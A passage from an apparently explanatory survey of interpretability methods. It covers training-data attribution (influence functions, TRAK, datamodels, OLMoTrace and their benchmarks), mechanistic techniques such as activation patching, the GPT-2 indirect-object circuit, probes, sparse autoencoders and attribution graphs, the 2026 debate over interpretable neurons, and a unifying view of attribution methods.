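where θₜ stands for the parameters at time t. In its full form, the method follows every step and can give different scores to two copies of an example that the model saw at different times. The practical version uses only a few saved checkpoints. It misses what happened between them, and gives both copies the same score because their gradients at any one checkpoint are identical.

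Datamodels estimate the effects of all the training examples from one shared set of retraining runs. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output on the test case, and fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were included, as LIME does with the parts of an input. The formula has one coefficient for each training example, which is that example's score, so fitting it still takes a large number of training runs.

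TRAK estimates the same kind of scores from a few trained models. It assumes that the output changes linearly as the parameters move away from their trained values. It then uses a random projection to compress each gradient into a shorter list of numbers, roughly preserving the angles between gradients, and estimates the scores from these shorter lists. It averages the results over the trained models. Barez and colleagues report that TRAK matches the quality of datamodels with much less computation.

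### OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace looks for exact matches between a model's output and its training text, which requires access to the full training corpus but no gradients. A sorted index of every position in the corpus makes the search fast. For each word of the output, the tool finds the longest stretch of text starting there that also appears in the corpus. It adjusts the stretch so that it doesn't cut through a word, and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model wrote a Chinese story about a girl who loves reading. OLMoTrace found one passage of the story in the pretraining text and another in the later instruction training examples.

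A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model would have written something else without it. The tool is also of little use when an answer combines many sources. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model translating an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. Gradient-based attribution pointed to a celebrity biography that alternated between English and Chinese. The biography shared no sentences with the output, but could have helped the model learn to translate.

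### Influence functions and actual retraining

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the average loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested influence scores on a tiny network that classified iris flowers, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, but only 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 neurons per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. Approximating the Hessian made little difference, so most of the error had other causes.

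*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that three differences accounted for most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining in every task. First, retraining normally starts from random parameters, whereas the influence function describes a small movement from the trained ones. Second, users have to add a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, and this term holds the parameters close to their current values. Third, if the original training stopped early, part of the change from retraining comes from training for longer. The straight-line approximation, which caused the error in the example with 1, 2 and 6, contributed much less.

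Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately approximate what would happen if a model had to get worse at one example while its parameters and its predictions on the training data stayed as close as possible to what they are now. This quantity, called the proximal Bregman response function, differs from the effect of retraining the model from scratch. In five networks that classified handwritten digits, influence scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the response function and −0.55 to 0.45 with the effect of retraining.

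An answer to this other question can still be useful, for instance in finding mislabelled examples. But it is poor evidence of how a model would behave if its developer had left a particular book out of the training data. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the same quantity and left open how well that quantity reflects real training. They expected it to miss large changes, such as the formation of complex circuits.

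### Variation between training runs

Leave-one-out retraining is an unreliable standard. Two training runs on the same data produce different models if they start from different random parameters or use the examples in a different order. The effect of removing one example can be smaller than this difference. Basu and colleagues found that even actual retraining gave noisy results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

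One remedy is to average over several runs, as TRAK does. Barez and colleagues describe a newer approach that estimates how the dataset affects the whole distribution of outputs across runs, rather than the output of a single model. Another remedy is to remove many examples at once, which has a larger effect, but Bae and colleagues found that this sharply increases the error of the straight-line approximation.

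### The bias towards shared words

Attribution methods often favour training examples that share words with the test case, as they did for Grosse and colleagues' smaller model, so they may be no better than keyword search. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight, and doesn't use the model. Yet it beat gradient-based methods on two earlier benchmarks that tested whether a method could find the documents stating a given fact, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*.

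*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that those benchmarks made the task too easy for keyword search, because a document that states a fact usually contains the same names as the question. Its own benchmark replaces some of the names in the training documents, for example Microsoft with Google, so that they no longer match the names in the question. The table gives the share of relevant documents that each method placed in its top 50.

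| Method | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Gradient product | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gradient similarity, ignoring length | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| EK-FAC | 0.47 | 0.49 | not tested |

Most attribution methods now beat keyword search, but the plain gradient product did worse than keyword search on the largest model. Comparing activations, which needs no gradients, did as well on that model as the best gradient method in the table.

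Jiao and colleagues also tested whether attribution could find harmful examples hidden in a large set of harmless ones. When they added safe examples that looked similar, such as polite refusals of toxic requests, the attribution methods mistook many of the refusals for harmful examples. On the smaller Llama model, the score of LESS, a gradient-based method, fell from 0.70 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. In a third task, choosing training data for a model with a billion parameters, a classifier that rated the educational value of web pages did about as well as the best attribution method or better, and no method was best at everything.

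A document can state a fact without having affected the model. BM25 gives the same ranking for every model, even one that was not trained on the documents, and it cannot find examples that pass on a trait without mentioning it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) therefore tested the methods by retraining the model without the examples each one chose. Loss on the model's sentences rose more when the examples were chosen by the paper's own gradient-based method than when they were chosen by BM25.

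### Why gradient methods overlook relevant documents

Yu and colleagues investigated the failures by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts. One task taught the model that a made-up function always returns a certain value. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew exactly which documents had taught them to the model.

TRAK recovered about 90% of the relevant documents when there was one document per fact, but under 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC's recovery rate fell from 70% to 45% with the same change. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's recovery rate to nearly zero. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the made-up function names were easy to match.

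Yu and colleagues traced the problem to two standard choices. A document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact, so irrelevant tokens drown out the important ones. The usual loss, −ln p, makes this worse. As the model becomes more confident of a token, the gradient shrinks towards zero, so the facts it has learned best leave the weakest trace. The researchers replaced this loss with the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)). The two gradients are related by

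gradient of −ln p = (1 − p) × gradient of −ln(p/(1 − p))

At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is therefore a hundredth as large. In one difficult setting, the new loss raised the share of relevant documents found by the plain gradient product from 1% to 35%. Using the new loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%.

The new loss also helped on real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents from an existing benchmark and retrained the model eight times. Its accuracy on the facts fell by 40% with TRAK's revised ranking, compared with 8% with the original ranking. For EK-FAC with both changes, the drop grew from 30% to 46%. Counting only the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark. Some earlier failures were thus due to how researchers applied the methods, not to a lack of information in the gradients.

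### Tests that remove a whole kind of example

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on models trained from scratch. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact. They then took the test cases that only the first model got right and checked whether the ten most influential sentences were of the kind they had removed.

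For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the training examples that influence functions picked out were relevant. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, whereas keyword search found them perfectly because it only had to match words like "himself". Influence functions did better than keyword search on most of the other patterns. Many of their apparent mistakes were indirectly relevant, since a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". K-FAC gave the most consistent results, and comparing gradients without the Hessian gave the worst. However, the models were small, and the researchers trained only one for each setting.

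Different kinds of method may also detect different kinds of influence. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared twelve methods on seven language models. Methods that used the same source of information, such as gradients, activations or shared words, were partly interchangeable, but rankings based on different sources only partly agreed. Barez and colleagues mention recent methods that score training examples by their influence on an internal feature instead of the model's output.

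Sindlinger and colleagues also found that influence functions were weak at tracing facts. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences found by K-FAC mentioned only one part. Some of these may be real causes of the model's answers, because a model can guess an answer partly from how often a name appears. Indeed, removing the sentences that supported the facts reduced this model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Others probably ranked highly because the researchers scaled the scores in a way that gave extra weight to names in very short sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

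## How does mechanistic analysis find what happens inside a network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network by changing something inside it while it processes a sentence and observing how the output changes. One much-studied sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes such sentences. They subtracted the logit of the wrong name (here "John") from the logit of the right one ("Mary"). Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

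### Activation patching

Activation patching tests which activations carry the information behind a prediction. It takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence, and the researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes a sentence that lacks the relevant information, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The model now has no reason to prefer "Mary" to "John".
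3. In the restored run, it processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. This could be the output of one attention head at the last word. The later layers then compute their results from the altered activation.

The score of the activation is the share of the original effect that it brings back:

score = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

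If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 2.1 in the restored run, the score is 0.6. The two sentences have the same grammar, so the score reflects information about the names, not sentence structure.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. This tests whether the activation is necessary, whereas restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient. Wang and colleagues patched in this direction and limited where the change could spread. For example, they let a head's altered output reach the logits directly but not through other heads. This method, called path patching, separates a head's direct effect from its indirect effects.

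### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output. Three heads in the late layers had the largest direct effect in favour of "Mary". At the last word, these "name mover" heads put most of their attention weight on the indirect object and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated each head's output with all its attention weight on a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

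The name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because four other heads collect information at the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to that name. These four depend on heads that detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Together the heads carry out a short algorithm: find the names, discard any repeated name, and output the remaining one. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. One class lowers the score of the correct name, and the researchers speculate that this limits the loss when the model is wrong.

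To test the circuit, they ablated the attention heads outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. With only the circuit's heads intact, the model kept 87% of the logit difference. However, they left the MLP blocks in place, and the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP block after the first layer. The circuit therefore explains only the attention part of the computation.

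When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They identified eight of these backup heads, four of which had closely resembled name movers before the removal. The backups may result from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. Because of backup heads, ablation can make an important head look unimportant, just as occlusion gives "voters" and "elected" a score of zero when either word would be enough.

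### Induction heads

The circuit also contains two induction heads. An induction head works with a "previous token" head in an earlier layer to continue a repeated name such as "Barack Obama". At the first "Obama", the previous token head adds information about the preceding word, "Barack", to the residual stream. At the second "Barack", the induction head uses this information to attend to the first "Obama" and copies that word to the output.

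Researchers test for induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the second pass, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and raise that token's logit. The model cannot have memorised a random sequence, so it can only succeed by using the repetition. Both heads in GPT-2 small passed this test. But the same head can have different roles in different tasks. In the indirect-object circuit, the output of these heads signals where the first "John" was, rather than making the model repeat "went", the word that followed it.

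### Scores and algorithms

Patching is a form of component attribution. It identifies which parts matter for a prediction but not what they compute, so Wang and colleagues needed further experiments to work out the algorithm. In one, they constructed inputs that changed the position of the first "John" separately from the name itself. Changing either one affected the name movers' attention, but changing the position had the larger effect.

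Knowing the algorithm also lets researchers predict how the model will handle new inputs, which a list of important heads does not. If GPT-2 small discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it favor the wrong name. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence the model had to complete. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these passages without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the heads behave on them.

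### Attribution patching

A sentence of 14 tokens gives GPT-2 small 144 × 14 = 2,016 combinations of head and position, and activation patching needs a separate run for each. Testing every neuron in a large model this way is impractical. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

score ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with the activation. The method covers every component with one clean run, one corrupted run and one gradient calculation.

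This assumes that the output changes in a straight line between the two activations. If the output has levelled off before the clean activation, the gradient there is 0, so the activation scores 0 even if actually patching it changes the output a lot. Integrated Gradients avoids this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used ten points, which takes ten gradient calculations instead of one.

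### Probes and concept directions

Probes test whether a layer's activations contain information about a chosen concept. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe them as linear classifiers trained on a model's activations. To detect whether a text is about politics, for instance, a researcher collects activations for texts that are and texts that aren't, then fits

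probability = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights, b is a number and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The vector w is then a concept direction for politics. A simpler way to get one is to subtract the average activation for the other texts from the average for the political ones. Gurnee and colleagues limited their probes to k neurons and varied k, to measure how many neurons the model uses to represent a concept.

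A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. For example, a probe trained to identify political texts may have learned to detect dates, if those texts contain more dates than others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. To establish a cause, researchers have to intervene by removing the concept direction from the activations or adding more of it, then check whether the output changes as expected.

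### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the concepts that a researcher thought to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders find concept directions without labelled examples. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) explains the reasoning behind this method. A network may represent more internal features than it has neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. Each internal feature would then be a direction across several neurons, and each neuron would contribute to several internal features. This would explain why one InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and cars.

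Superposition works best when few internal features are active at once. Suppose two neurons represent three features, with directions at equal angles: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is active, with strength 2, the neurons' activations are about (−1, 1.73). The dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. Setting negative numbers to 0 leaves 0, 2 and 0, the correct strengths. But if the first and second features are both active with strength 1, the same calculation gives ½, ½ and 0, so each appears at half its true strength.

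A sparse autoencoder learns the directions from many examples of activations. It converts an activation vector h into m strengths, where m is usually much larger than the number of entries in h, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here aᵢ is the strength of internal feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Training adjusts the vectors eᵢ, dᵢ and b and the numbers cᵢ to make ĥ close to h, with a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. Researchers then work out what each internal feature stands for, usually from the texts on which it is strongest.

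The rebuilt vector is never exact, and small errors can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model's residual stream made the model's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computation. The estimate relied on extrapolation and is unlikely to hold exactly for newer autoencoders. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the claim seemed true, though it was difficult to convert the loss in prediction quality into computation. He guessed that sparse autoencoders could still be useful.

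Arora and colleagues also describe how an autoencoder may split one concept among several internal features, or how a specific feature may absorb cases that belong to a more general one. For example, a feature for "cities" might not respond to Paris because another feature responds only to Paris. They note that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse autoencoders in practical applications. A probe is therefore usually the better choice for detecting a known concept, but this objection is weaker when the aim is to discover concepts that nobody thought to label.

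### Attribution graphs and replacement models

The attribution graphs that Anthropic researchers developed in 2025 trace paths from the input words through a model's internal features to its output. They differ from the graphs of the same name that link the sentences in a model's written reasoning. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It may have memorised the answer, or it may first identify the state as Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. In the second case, the graph should contain a feature for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", even though the prompt doesn't mention Texas.

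To draw such a graph, researchers use a replacement model, a version of the network whose steps are easier to trace. Anthropic's version replaces the MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they use internal features to estimate the output of MLP blocks instead of rebuilding a single activation. Arora and colleagues keep the original neurons and freeze certain quantities, such as the attention weights, at their values for a given input. This leaves the output for that input unchanged and makes the remaining calculation linear, so contributions add up from layer to layer. In almost every comparison, one gradient calculation with this method gave better results than ten with Integrated Gradients.

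Both kinds of replacement leave something out. Transcoders don't reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, so researchers add the difference back as an error term. This corrects the total, but no one can say what the error term means, so a path that runs mainly through error terms explains little. With the attention weights frozen, the graph can't explain why a head attends where it does. In the indirect-object circuit, several heads work by changing the name movers' attention, and a graph with frozen attention would miss that effect.

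Researchers therefore have to check the graph on the original model. Arora and colleagues did so with Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, on the task of naming the capital of a given city's state. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state. Changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer, as expected if the model uses the intermediate step.

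### Locating a fact and editing it

One reason to find where a model stores a fact is to edit the fact there. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is a method for finding the layers involved. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores activations from the run without noise, usually in several neighbouring layers at once, and measures how much of the probability returns.

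The editing method ROME changes the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer, such as a false location. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a layer chosen from average tracing results. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing also predicts the best layer to edit for an individual fact. They applied ROME to 652 facts at several layers and compared its success with the tracing score at the same layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing scores raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, facts with higher tracing scores were slightly harder to edit.

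The edits had an average success score above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Someone editing the model therefore gains little from knowing where tracing locates a fact. One plausible explanation for the edits' success across layers is that a large enough addition to the residual stream at one layer can outweigh what the other layers contribute.

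Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study how models store facts. Tracing measures which activations restore a correct answer after noise is added to the input, whereas the edits changed weights to make the model give a false answer. When the researchers made the tasks more alike by editing the model to recover the correct answer from a noisy input, tracing scores were related to editing success. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better. Locating a fact and choosing where to edit it therefore need separate tests.

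### Several explanations for one behaviour

A model may contain two circuits, either of which is enough to do a task. A researcher may find only one and conclude that it explains the behaviour. Wang and colleagues faced a version of this problem when a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right answer's score, reproduced the model's performance about as well as their full circuit.

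To test a full circuit against a simpler one, researchers removed the same attention heads from each circuit and from the whole model, then compared the results. The full circuit matched the model more closely than the simpler one when they removed heads at random or a class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, both circuits failed to match the model. For the full circuit, the gap between circuit and model reached 87% of the original logit difference.

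*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem affects interpretability methods in general. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper reports that input attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters.

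They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which means stating how uncertain it is, testing it against explicit alternatives, and asking whether the data could single out one explanation. A random network can serve as a control, as in Adebayo and colleagues' tests of saliency maps. An explanation also gains support when it correctly predicts what the model does on new inputs. GPT-2 small's errors after a repeated "Mary" support the idea that the model detects repeated names, though they don't show that the 26 heads are the only ones involved.

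### The return to neurons in 2026

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed unreadable. In 2026 several groups disputed that neurons are unreadable. They studied the neurons inside MLP blocks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Because these neurons belong to the original model, studying them requires no second network and introduces no reconstruction error.

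Arora and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP block's output, which mixes the neurons' activations. Using the activations before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used their attribution method, circuits of neurons were as small and as faithful as circuits from sparse autoencoders. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons accounted almost entirely for the choice between verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". This is a narrow grammatical task, so the result provides little evidence about longer reasoning.

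Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader claim in October. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the InceptionV1 neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars.

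Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to a neuron's role growing in small steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main role, another 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He cautions that the figures depend on the weakest activation counted and on what qualifies as a single role.

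In November, Goodfire published a more detailed test, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by only 2.9%. An AI system described neurons, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time, although comparing with random text made the task easier. In a harder test, activations simulated word by word from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

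A neuron can also respond to unrelated inputs but have the same effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Bible. It adds "John" to the output in both cases, for John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

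In practical tests, neurons had some of the same limits as sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. It also reports that using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

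Critics dispute the significance of the findings. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) also reports Nanda's objection that the claim stretches the meaning of "readable". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Even accurate labels for every neuron would leave much of the algorithm unknown, because they wouldn't explain how thousands of neurons work together. Cammarata himself says the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question.

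The results may also depend on the texts researchers use. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would still predict the neurons' activations on nonsense, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to bypass its safety training. Unexpected behaviour is most likely on such inputs, so a description that works only on ordinary text would be of limited use in predicting it.

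## Do the three approaches use the same mathematics?

Zhang and colleagues argue that input, data and component attribution are versions of one problem. Each starts from a single output of the model, f(x), and scores every factor that might have influenced it. According to the paper, researchers in all three fields compute these scores with the same three techniques. Perturbation changes a factor and compares the outputs. Gradient methods estimate the effect of a change from how quickly the output changes as the factor changes. Linear approximation fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour. The grid below is a shortened version of the paper's.

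| Technique | Input attribution | Data attribution | Component attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation: change one factor | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Perturbation: average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradient at one point | Gradient × input | Gradient product | Attribution patching |
| Gradients along a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
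| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The methods match least closely in the row on paths. Integrated Gradients follows a line between two inputs, TracIn follows the parameters through training, and path patching follows connections through the network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these are different kinds of path and that the methods share an idea rather than an algorithm.

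### Linear approximation and gradients in detail

LIME, datamodels and COAR all fit a weighted sum of variables zᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if factor i is present and 0 otherwise. The researcher switches off random sets of factors, records the output each time and fits the coefficients, which become the scores. Switching off a factor means deleting a word in LIME, ablating a component in COAR, and training a new model without an example in datamodels. COAR would fit one coefficient for each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, and each observation would require one run of the model. Datamodels fit one coefficient for each photograph in a dataset of 50,000, and each observation requires training a new model.

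The gradient methods share a rule too:

effect of a change ≈ size of the change × rate at which the output responds

For input attribution, the change is the difference between a word's vector and its baseline. For attribution patching, it is the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. For data attribution, it is the drop in a training example's weight in the average loss, from 1/n to 0, when the example is removed. This weight affects the output only through the parameters. The influence function calculates the rate at which the output changes with the weight, using the inverse Hessian for the step from weight to parameters.

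Zhang and colleagues class the influence function as a second-order method because it contains the Hessian, but it still uses a straight line to estimate the effect of changing the weight. This is why it predicted a change of −1 instead of −1.5 when the 6 was removed from the numbers 1, 2 and 6. Attribution patching makes the same kind of error when the output levels off between two activations.

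### Local function approximation

The proof that eight input attribution methods share a structure comes from Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. Each method chooses the simple model g that best matches the real model f in some neighbourhood of the input. In symbols, it minimises

average over the neighbourhood of loss(f, g)

The simple model is linear in all eight cases. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in the loss, which here measures the mismatch between f and g.

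LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch parts of the input on and off and compare the outputs of f and g. They differ in how much weight they give each on-off pattern. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, adds random noise to the input instead. The remaining four methods (plain gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) compare the slopes of f and g rather than their outputs.

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows how much the neighbourhood matters. Its slope is 1 up to x = 1 and 0 after that. If the loss is the squared difference between slopes, the best single slope is the average slope over the neighbourhood. For an input of x = 2:

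- Plain gradients shrink the neighbourhood to the point x = 2, where the slope is 0.
- SmoothGrad spreads points around 2 in a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of them fall below 1, so the average slope is 0.16.
- Integrated Gradients covers the line from 0 to 2, where the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the score of 1.

Each answer is right for its own neighbourhood. Han and colleagues prove, in what they call a "no free lunch" theorem, that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the class of simple models. Looking for the best method therefore makes sense only after choosing a neighbourhood. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) adds that common explanations are uninformative if the user can assume little or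 nothing about the model, but become informative if the user knows that the model is simple or robust.

The proof does not cover several well-known methods, including Guided Backpropagation, GradCAM and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value. It covers LIME only with an adjustment, because Han and colleagues require f and g to take the same kind of input, whereas the original LIME approximates a function of continuous values with a function of zeros and ones.

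### Does the result extend to data and components?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that component attribution approximates the model's predictions as a function of its components, and that data attribution approximates the model's weights as a function of the training data. They do not prove either claim, but readers can check both against the methods in the grid.

The conjecture works well for components. Let F(z) be the output when every component with zᵢ = 0 is ablated. COAR fits a weighted sum to F, as LIME does to f, and ablating one head at a time is occlusion applied to F. The researcher must choose a replacement for an ablated activation, such as zero or an average, just as a user of input attribution must choose a baseline.

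For data, let F(z) be the output of a model trained on only the examples with zᵢ = 1. Datamodels fit a weighted sum to this function. F describes the model's output rather than its weights, so the conjecture needs a small correction. The randomness of training is a larger problem. The same examples give a different output each time, so F has a definite value only as an average over many training runs.

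The full form of TracIn does not fit, because it can score two identical copies of an example differently. F has the same value whichever copy is removed, so an approximation of F should score both copies the same. TracIn describes the history of one training run, which the list of training examples does not determine.

Influence functions can also be described as approximating a function F. Bae and colleagues found that this F is a model that stays close to its current parameters and predictions, which can differ greatly from the retrained model one would expect. Function approximation therefore describes much of data attribution, though the methods approximate different functions.

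### A failure that all three share

If the methods share their mathematics, they should also share its faults. Suppose the output is 1 if factor A or factor B is present and 0 if neither is. When both are present, removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so each scores 0.

Shapley values give each factor ½, because whichever arrives first gets the full credit and each comes first in one of the two orders.

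Gradients have the same problem as single removals. A smooth version of the function is a + b − ab, where a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Its gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 when B is fully present. But Integrated Gradients averages this gradient along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where it falls steadily from 1 to 0, so A gets ½. A weighted sum fitted to all four combinations of A and B being present or absent, with each combination counted equally, also has coefficients of ½.

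| Technique | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one factor | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at one point | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |
| Gradients along a straight line | ½ | ½ |
| Linear approximation (equal weights) | ½ | ½ |

In data attribution, such a case arises when only one news report states a fact and the training data contains two copies of it. Leave-one-out retraining and influence functions give the copies identical scores, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a limitation that TracIn avoids. But Shapley values are also identical for duplicates, which is reasonable if the copies are interchangeable. The more serious fault of leave-one-out retraining is that it gives both copies a score of 0.

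The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example from component attribution. They match "A or B" only imperfectly, because only some of them resembled name movers before the removal, so part of the redundancy appeared in response to it. Barez and colleagues cite redundant pathways as one reason researchers rarely find a circuit that is both strictly necessary and sufficient for a behaviour.

Shapley values avoid the zeros but lose other information. They give A and B ½ each when either factor is enough and also when both are needed, so the scores alone don't show whether removing one factor would change nothing or destroy the prediction. Removing one factor at a time does distinguish the cases, because each factor scores 0 when either is enough and 1 when both are needed. Removing both together then shows that the zeros came from redundancy.

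The compute needed to test every pair grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and testing each pair takes one run per sentence. A thousand training examples form 499,500 pairs, and testing each pair takes a training run.

### Integrated Gradients in circuit discovery

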